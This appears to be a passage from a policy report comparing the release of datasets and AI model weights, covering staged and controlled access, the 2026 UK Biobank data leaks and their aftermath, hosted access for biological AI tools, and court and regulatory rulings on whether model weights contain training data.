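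People can also combine stages of a data release to learn something that no single stage reveals. Suppose a clinic first reports that 3 of its 10 patients aged 60 to 69 have HIV, then publishes a finer table showing that 2 of its 9 patients aged 60 to 68 have it. Anyone who knows who the clinic's only 69-year-old patient is can subtract one table from the other and learn that this patient has HIV. The clinic can't prevent this by withdrawing the first table, because people may have kept copies. By contrast, someone who has the largest GPT-2 model gains little from also having the smallest.

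Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. A hospital could publish synthetic records for researchers to use while writing their analysis software, then run the finished software on the real records itself. OpenAI did something similar in May 2019, when it released about 250,000 samples of GPT-2's writing for each combination of model size and settings it used. Researchers could use the samples to study bias and build detectors without having the larger models.

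Releasing synthetic patient records is useful, but the software that generates them may have memorised real patients' records, and the synthetic ones may leave out rare diseases. If the synthetic records cause no harm, a hospital still learns little about what would happen if it published the real ones, so a synthetic release works better as a substitute for publishing the real records than as a step towards it.

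### Releasing to approved users

Releasing data to a few approved users first is more promising if they work on the publisher's own computers, as in a trusted research environment. The publisher can then cut off access, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If users take copies away, any of them could leak the data. If each user independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent with 50 users and 87 per cent with 200. The same arithmetic applies to weights, and Solaiman and Brundage's team pointed out this trade-off when OpenAI was sharing GPT-2 with its partners. Mythos Preview's partners used a hosted model, so they had no weights to leak.

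The publisher's choice of early users also affects what it learns from a staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors would then have less reason to fear that an unflattering report would end their access. A similar board could choose the first users of a sensitive dataset and judge whether their results justify admitting more. For most personal data, though, approved access should probably be the final stage, because good behaviour by approved users doesn't show that everyone else can be trusted with a copy.

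### When governments wait

Governments face a similar decision about open weights. In July 2024 NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the US government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed. That was a reasonable way to avoid a premature rule, but NTIA was judging the models of 2024, which are far weaker than today's.

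Waiting to regulate keeps open the option of restricting future models, but not the ones developers publish in the meantime. The OECD describes the same problem with global warming, where a government that delays may avoid wasting money on the wrong measures, but the warming continues. The option-value argument therefore doesn't automatically favour restriction, because it depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. Published weights can't be recalled, and although a bad rule can usually be repealed, a company or research group that closes because of it may not come back.

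Several writers have proposed tiers of access to replace the choice between open and closed release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would let developers publish the weights of an advanced model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep the weights of the most capable systems private.

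These proposals place the burden of proof on the developer. That makes sense for a release that can't be reversed, but no developer can prove that nobody will ever find a harmful use for a model. Requiring such proof would rule out almost every powerful open-weight model, so the tiers depend on how much evidence counts as enough. Özcan and colleagues found no agreed standard for this, and they complain that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This also limits what a single cautious developer can achieve by staging.

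### The benefits of openness

The case for publishing weights is mostly that people can put them to use. Within months of GPT-2's first release, people had used it to correct grammar, complete code, write poetry and run chatbots. Running their own copy gives people privacy and the freedom to adapt the model. Solaiman and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* that it also lets them keep using the same version, whereas a company that hosts a model may change it without notice.

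These benefits are harder to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national incomes in the long run, and infer that open weights may have similar effects, though they acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. Opponents of release don't generally deny the benefits. In 2019, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the ground that fake media had never been so easy to generate.

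The main argument for publishing data is that researchers can correct errors in it, find the source of a model's biases, check for illegal or private material, and train a different model on the same records. OpenWebText's millions of downloads suggest that demand for such data is high. Still, fewer people have the skill and computing power to do this work than to use a finished model.

People who favour restricting data can reply that approved researchers could do much of this work without a public copy, and that a summary may sometimes be enough. OpenAI published a list of the 1,000 most common sources in GPT-2's training data to help researchers study bias. Hosted access is a poorer substitute for weights, because it doesn't give users privacy, a fixed version or the freedom to alter the model. Restricting personal data may therefore lose less of the benefit of release than restricting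 weights does. This isn't true of public text, because the people who most need open data are often outsiders whom a committee wouldn't think to approve.

### Must open-source AI include its training data?

In ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may inspect, change and share the code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, published a version for AI in October 2024. This version requires developers to release the weights and the code, but for the training data it requires only information detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

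The organisation's reason was that developers may lawfully train on data they can't share, such as medical records. Under a stricter rule, a model for diagnosing disease could be open source only if the patients' records were public. Critics reply that nobody can fully study or change a model without the data it was trained on. The Free Software Foundation, an older group that campaigns for users' freedom to alter software, accepts that withholding medical data can be morally justified, but it would still call a system trained on withheld data nonfree. Özcan and colleagues say the 2024 definition maintains the comprehensive standards of open science and open-source software, but these critics would disagree.

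A description was enough for OpenWebText because Gokaslan and Cohen could collect similar pages themselves. No description of a hospital's records, however detailed, would let an outsider collect similar ones. The requirement for an equivalent system is therefore hardest to meet where the reason to keep the data private is strongest. Özcan and colleagues ask developers to specify which components they are releasing. Describing a model trained on hospital records as "open weights, private patient records" would be clearer than calling it open source, and would not require the hospital to publish anyone's file.

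## Controlled access to data and the UK Biobank leaks

Controlled access lets researchers use data that can't be published, such as hospital patients' records. The holder gives access only to approved users who accept its conditions. It can send each user a copy under a contract, or keep the records in a trusted research environment and let users analyse them there. UK Biobank, which holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, has used both methods, and records have leaked under each.

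### The Five Safes

Many holders of sensitive data plan their controls around the Five Safes, a 2003 framework from Britain's Office for National Statistics. *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) gives the usual meaning of each item. The *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), which resulted from UK Biobank's inquiry into the leaks, describes UK Biobank's own version.

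| Item | Usual meaning | UK Biobank's version |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Only trained, accredited researchers get access | Staff vet all researchers |
| Safe projects | The use is appropriate, ethical and of public benefit | Only approved health research in the public interest |
| Safe data | The holder removes names and supplies no more detail than necessary | Staff remove names and other identifying details |
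| Safe settings | Researchers work in a secure, controlled environment | A contract sets strict security requirements |
| Safe outputs | Someone checks results before they leave | Staff review researchers' publications |

No single safeguard is enough. Vetting keeps out some dishonest users, but honest users can still make mistakes. Project approval limits what researchers may do with the records, but those limits are hard to enforce once researchers have a copy. Removing names makes people harder to recognise, though a few ordinary details may still identify them. A secure setting prevents free copying, but researchers need to take their results out to publish them.

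Most secure environments have an "airlock", where a checker examines each file a researcher asks to export for individual records or counts so small that they could reveal someone. *Trust without safeguards*, a letter in the BMJ, argues that researchers are not experts in this kind of risk, so someone independent should review the files they export.

UK Biobank's version was weaker on the last two items. Its contract required institutions to protect their copies of the data, but UK Biobank couldn't see what happened to those copies. Reviewing publications can catch a table that is too detailed, but not a data file that nobody mentions in a paper. In March 2026 the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that the newer platform also seemed to have no output checking, and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. Records from the platform went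 on sale the next month.

### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened to researchers in 2012. An approved institution signed a contract, downloaded the data and promised to delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. This was standard practice at the time, and it was good for science. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, leading to over 18,000 papers.

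In 2021 UK Biobank opened an online platform to all its researchers, mainly because whole-genome data was too large to send out. Researchers could still download other data until mid-2024, when UK Biobank moved almost all new access to the platform. By then, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had been sent copies of data.

### Files on GitHub

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some researchers uploaded UK Biobank participants' records along with it. UK Biobank found the first case in 2022. By the time *The Guardian* reported on the problem in March 2026, UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices over files on the code-sharing site GitHub. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people, about four-fifths of the participants.

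A takedown notice can remove the copy on GitHub, but others may already have copied it without UK Biobank knowing. UK Biobank also got files removed from a separate code archive. To prevent new leaks, it introduced compulsory training, a tool that researchers must use to check their code before publishing it, and daily automated searches of code-sharing sites.

With one volunteer's agreement, *The Guardian* tried to find her in the leaked data. It identified her hospital diagnoses using her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

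UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied that the files contained no names, addresses, exact birth dates or health service numbers. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, he told participants that the woman had supplied the matching facts herself, and that in 14 years UK Biobank had seen no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly. He is right that the test didn't show a stranger could find her, but a relative, colleague or former partner might well know when she was born and what surgery she had.

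Rocher and Morley point out that under the British regulator's guidance, data is personal if someone could re-identify the people in it using public sources and standard investigative techniques, so removing names doesn't determine how much protection the data needs.

The absence of known cases of re-identification is also weak evidence, because someone who recognised a colleague in a leaked file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. The committee's report nevertheless presents this as a re-identification rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years. It also says that research on re-identification lacks "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour", and recommends commissioning more.

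### Records for sale

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was on sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank's monitoring had not detected the listings. Its staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer individual participants' records. One of these described data on all 500,000 volunteers.

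UK Biobank replaces names with code numbers and could check which numbers it had given to each project, so even a screenshot could be enough to trace a leak. It traced one listing to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital, where a postgraduate had used a colleague's login, and another to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had exported data through a registered researcher's account.

The code numbers in the remaining listing's screenshot belonged to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset on offer matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. In June UK Biobank still couldn't explain the mismatch. It banned Chao-Yang and a partner hospital from further access, along with Second Xiangya and Tongji.

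Jefferson and Smith repeat the British government's account that accredited institutions obtained the data legitimately and someone then misused it. But at Second Xiangya and Tongji, the person who exported the records was not an approved user, so the controls on who could access the data had failed as well as the controls on outputs. UK Biobank relied heavily on the hospitals for this information and had little chance to verify it.

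Alibaba removed the listings with help from both governments, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the records. This is hard to confirm because Xianyu carries only the advertisement, and sellers deliver the files some other way, such as through an online storage service. Removing a listing therefore doesn't delete the seller's copy. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of the Tongji data, so the seller of that data was evidently able to supply it. Tongji later reported that it had inspected the seller's storage devices and found no other UK Biobank data.

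### How the records left the platform

Since August 2024, the platform had blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed their results. UK Biobank believes the people responsible modified participants' records and then exported them, which would have made the records look like results. The company running the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

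UK Biobank suspended all access on 23 April at the government's request. In a second letter to participants, Collins announced a strict limit on the size of exported files, with daily monitoring. A size limit would stop someone from exporting the whole dataset, but a small file can still hold a lot of sensitive information. A file with 20 characters for each of 500,000 people, enough for a month of birth and a few diagnosis codes, would take up only 10 megabytes.

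UK Biobank then decided to keep the platform closed until it could check outputs. In 2025 it had already agreed with the government and NHS England that family doctors' records would not go on the platform without such checks. It was developing an automated system because it estimated that manual checking would take more than 80 full-time staff.

That is a substantial drawback, but the closure also disrupted research. UK Biobank stopped analyses that were already running and told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Researchers complained about missed thesis deadlines and delays to funded projects.

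### The Oversight Committee's findings

The Oversight Committee's report was published on 4 June and came with an apology for not policing researchers' use of the data quickly enough. The report made nine recommendations, including output checks, an outside security review, a permanent security team and audits of earlier downloads. It also criticised UK Biobank for taking a week to tell its full board and for contacting participants so slowly that some learned of the sale from the news. According to UK Biobank, the committee took advice from an outside risk expert, but three of its five members were UK Biobank trustees.

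By 22 May, 276 of the about 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw. The small number suggests most volunteers still supported the study, though some may not have read the letter. Withdrawing can stop future research on a person's data, but it can't delete a copy that a seller has kept.

Before the Xianyu listings came to light, Rocher and Morley warned that public trust can collapse on a much larger scale. England abandoned Care.data, a planned database of family doctors' records, in 2016 after privacy concerns led 1.5 million people to opt out.

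UK Biobank is only one of about 100 secure environments for health data in Britain, and no mandatory standard covers them all. Jefferson and Smith want independent accreditation. The government's July guidance on human genomic data focuses on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations*.

### Recalling the earlier copies

Checking what leaves the platform does not affect copies that researchers have already downloaded. UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. In April 2026, another 1,200 or so projects were still running and could keep their downloads until they finished. The last of them will finish in April 2027.

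Even if each of the 1,500 institutions had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its copy, the chance of at least one leak would be about 78 per cent.

UK Biobank is in a better position than Microsoft was with MS-Celeb-1M, because it knows which institutions received the data and has a contract with each that allows it to audit whether they have deleted their copies. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, adds that only institutions that have met their deletion obligations will regain access to the platform. This gives researchers who still need the data a strong reason to comply, but an institution that has finished its work has much less reason to. An auditor may be able to inspect a university's servers, but probably not a memory stick that a former student took home.

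### The phased reopening

Collins planned to reopen the platform in phases from September 2026, at first without letting researchers download any results. Manual checks would allow a limited number of downloads later in the year, and an automated system would follow in early 2027. The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October he announced that an outside security company had confirmed the platform met security requirements, and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and health-data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) ("Tracing the Xianyu health data leak: UK Biobank to tighten its checks").

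The staged reopening appears to be going ahead. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* invites researchers to a session on 16 December about using the platform and what they can export from it. UK Biobank hopes to accept new research applications in late 2026, but its *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release of new data in the first half of 2027.

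Even with a good airlock, AI models will be hard to screen, because a checker can't see memorised records in the weights. The committee saw a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and asked for an urgent review. UK Biobank could refuse to let such models leave the platform, as All of Us does.

A platform also cannot stop approved users from reading the data. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science*, a letter in *Nature*, makes this point in calling for real-time audits and international penalties. A researcher who recognises a neighbour's record can remember the diagnosis and repeat it, and no output check would catch that. But nobody can memorise the records of 400,000 people, so trusted research environments are still very useful for limiting the size of a leak.

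### Hosted and managed access to models

Hosted access to a model is the closest equivalent to a trusted research environment for data. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can monitor users and cut them off, much as the environment's operator can.

Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed a version of this for biological AI tools, which they call managed access, in a January 2026 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Their scheme, as summarised in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), has four risk levels, from very low, for a tool that predicts how proteins interact, to high, for a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with functional data. Checks on users range from none to documentation of each project and oversight by the user's institution. The checks also depend on whether the user gets the weights or only hosted access.

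Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can both reduce risk and widen access, because a developer who keeps control of a tool can safely offer it to more people. The scheme would complement the Biosecurity Data Levels, which control the data used to train such tools.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by an academic, praises the scheme but argues that university laboratories are unlikely to adopt it. Promotion committees have only recently begun to value open-source software, and most would give no credit for a managed release. A laboratory would also have to pay to run the service for years, whereas uploading the weights to a public site costs almost nothing.

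Checking outputs is harder for a biological model than for health records. A medical researcher usually wants to export a general finding, such as how much smoking raises the risk of a disease, and the checker only has to make sure that it doesn't include any individual's details. Someone using a protein-design tool wants to export the design itself. A harmless design and a dangerous one may look alike, so the checker has to understand what each would do.

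### What a leak costs

A limit on outgoing data protects a large model much better than it protects health records, because part of a weights file is usually useless without the rest, while a leak of part of a dataset exposes the people in that part. At 10 megabytes a day, copying the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 220 years, but the list of birth months and diagnoses described above could be copied in a day. The limit is less effective for biological tools, which are often small. A protein model with 3 billion weights takes up about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it could be copied in less than two years.

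Misuse of a login also has different consequences for hosted models and datasets. A person using someone else's account on a hosted model loses access when the developer closes the account and keeps only the answers, though even one answer could be dangerous if the model is good at designing pathogens. The people who used colleagues' accounts on UK Biobank's platform took the records themselves.

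If a model's complete weights leak, closing accounts no longer helps. Such a leak could be far worse than any leak of health records if the model is a high-risk biological one. For most other models, the developer can at least build a better one.

UK Biobank can't replace its data in the same way. If too many people stop trusting the study, a new one would need about two decades to follow another half a million people for as long.

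## How the law treats published data and published weights

UK Biobank's contracts bind only the institutions that signed them. Someone who copies a leaked file from GitHub has signed no such contract, so only general law can restrict what they do with the copy. Copyright, privacy and export laws covered data long before large AI models existed, but it was unclear how far they applied to weights. Courts and regulators have had to decide whether a model contains its training data.

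### Do weights contain the data?

If the law treats a model's weights as containing a song or someone's address, publishing the weights also publishes the song or address. Anyone who could object to the dataset could then also object to the model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must pose an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method anyone is reasonably likely to use.

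Hamburg's privacy regulator had taken the opposite view five months earlier. It argued that language models store no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the mathematical relations between them. This argument is hard to reconcile with the recovery of an entire Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B.

The Board's test for anonymity will be harder to meet for a model with open weights. The Board noted that regulators may reach different conclusions about a model that only a company's employees can use and one that an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. The same model might therefore count as anonymous while its developer hosts it and filters its answers, and as personal data once the developer publishes its weights. A dataset of named people is personal data whether or not it is published.

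Copyright courts have split on a similar question, whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. Versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT had reproduced song lyrics without any deceptive prompting. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) quotes the court's finding that the lyrics "are reproducibly fixed in the models". The judges did not think they needed to know in detail how memorisation works.

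EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access and the owner has not objected. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that this exception covered the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data but not the training itself. The court therefore treated the weights more strictly than the dataset. A developer may assemble a file of lyrics for analysis, but infringes copyright if the model memorises them. The exception covers only copying, so the developer still couldn't put the file online.

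The same court ruled against Suno, an American music generator, in July 2026. GEMA's representatives had entered a song's lyrics, title and style, but no melody, and repeated the prompt until the model produced something close to the original. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that this took 176 attempts for one of the six songs and 4 for the easiest. The judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards detail but still counts as a copy.

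The need for 176 attempts weakens the evidence of memorisation, because a model that writes enough tunes may come close to a famous one by chance. A good way to check would be to use Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues' method for text, entering the same number of prompts for songs outside the training data and seeing how often the model comes as close.

The court rejected one of GEMA's claims because a user who may need 176 attempts to get a song can't get it whenever they choose. But it held that Suno had communicated the songs to the public by offering the model. That reasoning could be a serious problem for publishers of open weights, who also offer a model to the public, although the case concerned Suno's hosted service rather than downloads.

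Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the OpenAI ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the exception for data mining. He has a point, since no developer can yet promise that a large language model has memorised nothing. The judges in the Suno case accepted this consequence, saying that the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted data if developers can't prevent memorisation, and added that not all models memorise their training data. Neither judgment is final, and OpenAI's appeal was still undecided in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

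A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London rejected a claim by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI. Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion outside Britain, so Getty dropped its complaint about the training. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*, the judge accepted that an intangible file could be such a copy, but only if it contained a reproduction of Getty's pictures. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes her finding that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy".

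The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* calls the two rulings directly contradictory. The courts applied different tests, since the Munich judges considered what people could get out of the model and the London judge considered what was inside it. But much of the difference between the rulings comes from what each claimant tried to prove. GEMA produced outputs that matched particular songs, whereas Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Stable Diffusion also had room for only a byte or two per training image. A British court that saw a language model reproduce a whole book might well find that the model contained a copy.

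Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty's case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. A key issue is whether a model must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. If Getty wins, weights could infringe because of how their developer made them, even if no trace of any photograph remains. That would go further than the Munich finding, which depends on the model having memorised the works.

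The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. A Hungarian publisher's case against Google includes questions about training, but the court's adviser recommended in November 2026 not answering them. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. He did think that training on protected works involves copying them. The court has not yet ruled and does not have to follow his advice.

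### When data was wrongly obtained, must the model go too?

A regulator can object to a model because of how the developer got the data, even if none of the data remains in the weights. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took this approach in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photographs of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It had also used faces from customers' photographs to develop a face-recognition system, which it sold to businesses without giving them the photographs.

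The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete the photographs from closed accounts, the face vectors it had made without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs or videos. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said the company had to forfeit "the fruits of its deception". If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it could have kept selling a face-recognition system it had improved by breaking its promises.

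The FTC used the remedy again in several later settlements:

- In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms derived from data that its diet app had collected from young children without their parents' permission.
- In 2023 Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, agreed to delete models derived from customers' private videos that its staff had unlawfully reviewed.
- Later that year the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete the images and any models built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

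These were settlements, so they don't show whether the FTC could win such an order against a company that fought it. The companies could also delete their own copies of the models, but if Everalbum had published its recogniser as open weights, the order would not have bound the people who had downloaded it.

Deleting the model also suits some cases better than others. Everalbum's facial recognition model depended heavily on its customers' faces, but a large language model may have learned from millions of sources, only one of which its developer obtained illegally. If that model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, destroying it over one source would often be out of proportion to the harm. A fine may be too weak, though, if the developer can treat it as the price of the data.

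American policy has since become less favourable to such orders. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order concerned fake reviews and did not involve deleting a model, so cancelling it doesn't show that the FTC has given up model deletion as a remedy.

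European regulators can also order a company to delete a dataset or a model, but their decision depends more on whether the model contains personal data. Under Opinion 28/2024, EU privacy law does not apply to the later operation of an unlawfully trained model if the model is anonymous, though the developer may still face a penalty for the training. Under the FTC's approach, by contrast, Everalbum could have lost its face recogniser even if nobody could recover a face from it.

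The settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors applied to the data but not the models. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, meaning American copyright law allowed it without permission. He also ruled that Anthropic had no right to download pirated books and keep them in a permanent library. In September Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

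Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded and the copies it had made from them. The settlement did not require it to delete or retrain any model, because Alsup's ruling had left the authors with a claim over Anthropic's library of pirated books but not over training. Destroying the files did little to make the books less available, since other people could use the pirate libraries where Anthropic got them.

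Another American case could still lead to an order against a model. The copyright statute lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of items used to reproduce them. The *New York Times* relied on this in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, asking the court to order the destruction of GPT models that incorporated its articles. That request would be stronger if courts decided that weights contain copies. American judges have not generally had to decide this, and Taylor Wessing notes that when a court ruled in favour of Meta over its Llama models in 2025, it did not analyse whether the weights were copies.

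The Munich orders come closer to requiring that a model be removed. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, OpenAI must not store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Suno must stop offering the disputed model there. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court recognised the difficulty of removing training data from a model but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. The firm suggests output filters, licences and retraining of future versions. Users of an open-weight model can remove a filter, so a licence from the songwriters may be the only practical way to make an existing version lawful.

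### Which acts of release are regulated?

Some laws regulate how people build, sell or export datasets and models, regardless of who owns the material in them. Most of these laws cover only datasets or only models.

| Rule | State in December 2026 | Data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on untargeted face scraping | Applies since February 2025 | Covers AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by scraping | No separate ban on publishing a recogniser |
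| EU duties for general-purpose models | Apply to new models since August 2025 | Developers must summarise their training data | Open-source models have fewer duties |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Does not cover photographs | Covers apps, but bare weights are a harder case |
| US rule on bulk sensitive data | Applies since April 2025 | Limits deals that give certain countries access | Matters if a model can disclose the records |
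| US export rule on weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 | None | Would have covered the most powerful closed models |
| China's draft export controls | Proposed in October 2026 | Separate rules cover genetic data | Would cover sending restricted models abroad |

**Face databases.** The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban applies to collecting the faces, so reposting an existing face dataset such as MegaFace is probably outside it, although privacy law may still apply. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude scraping faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictional people. The ban therefore restricts building databases that could identify people, but doesn't generally stop developers from training models on their photographs.

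The AI Act exempts open-source developers of general-purpose models from preparing some of the technical documentation that regulators and other companies could otherwise demand. Developers lose this exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a new model trained at that scale would presumably not qualify for the exemption. Özcan and colleagues add that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models encourages safeguards before release because monitoring open weights afterwards is difficult.

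Even exempt developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They use the Commission's template to name large public datasets and list the most heavily scraped websites. These summaries could help the publisher of a withdrawn dataset find models trained on it, which is rarely possible using the labels on Hugging Face. Someone who publishes a dataset without training a model has no similar duty under the Act.

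The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover practices the Act prohibits, so a developer can't escape its new ban on nudification apps by publishing an app's code. An amendment added the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The ban clearly fits a website that undresses people in uploaded photographs. It may be less effective against an add-on file that lets a model depict one particular woman, because the Act treats a model as a component that needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

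The AI Act places no duties on people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so if a boy makes fake nudes of a classmate at home, criminal law has to address it. A separate EU directive requires member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027. In the United States, the 2025 Take It Down Act makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws cover the images but do not take the model that produced them out of circulation.

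The US Justice Department's rule on bulk data is meant to keep Americans' sensitive data from six countries, including China and Russia. It bans selling or licensing large sets of this data to companies linked to those countries, and restricts other deals that would give them access. "Large" means more than 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for faceprints and other biometric identifiers, and 10,000 for health records. The rule still applies if names are removed, which is sensible because a few details can identify someone.

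The rule covers models only in a limited way. In one of its examples, a chatbot can reproduce the health records it was trained on. A company that knows this and licenses the chatbot to a buyer linked to China may be giving that buyer access to the records. The case would be different if the chatbot couldn't disclose the records, however dangerous its capabilities were.

The rule also excludes data that is lawfully available to the public through unrestricted repositories. Blocking the sale of a file would achieve little if the buyer could download it for free. But the exclusion also means that lawfully publishing a genome collection would take it outside a rule meant to keep genomes from foreign governments.

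In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some of the most powerful models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule targeted the theft and transfer of secret weights, so it would not have stopped an American company from publishing its own.

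China's draft export rules could restrict publication more directly. They list 23 AI technologies and would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not letting foreigners use them through websites or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and other open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. If Chinese officials apply the rules to new open-weight models, they could stop a release before anyone downloads it. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

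### Copies already downloaded

Under EU privacy law, an organisation that made someone's data public and then has to erase it must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants their copies and links deleted. It does not have to make sure that they delete anything. The publisher of a face dataset, for example, could put the deletion request on the page that explains the withdrawal and email the researchers whose papers cite the data.

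The same duty could apply to weights that contain personal data, but it would be harder to carry out. Someone with a face dataset can delete one person's photographs and keep the rest, but someone with a model would have to stop using it, replace it with a retrained version or at least try to suppress that person's data.

European regulators can also act against each organisation that uses a copy. Under Opinion 28/2024, a company that deploys another developer's model should appropriately check whether the developer broke privacy law when training it. A European hospital that downloads a model is therefore responsible for its own use, even if the developer is abroad or no longer exists. But regulators have to know who is using the model, and privacy law doesn't cover purely personal use.

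Licence terms can also still apply when a copy is passed on, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence forbade it. Meta could in theory sue over such use, but a lawsuit would do little to stop a foreign army.

The law reaches furthest when possessing a file is itself a crime. Many countries treat child sexual abuse images this way, so police there can act against anyone who has a copy without showing where it came from or what the person planned to do with it. In 2025 the British government introduced legislation to extend this approach to AI models made to generate such images, with up to five years in prison for possession. Police still have to find the copies, and a possession ban is practical only for models with no legitimate use, because banning a general image model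 would criminalize the many people who use it lawfully.
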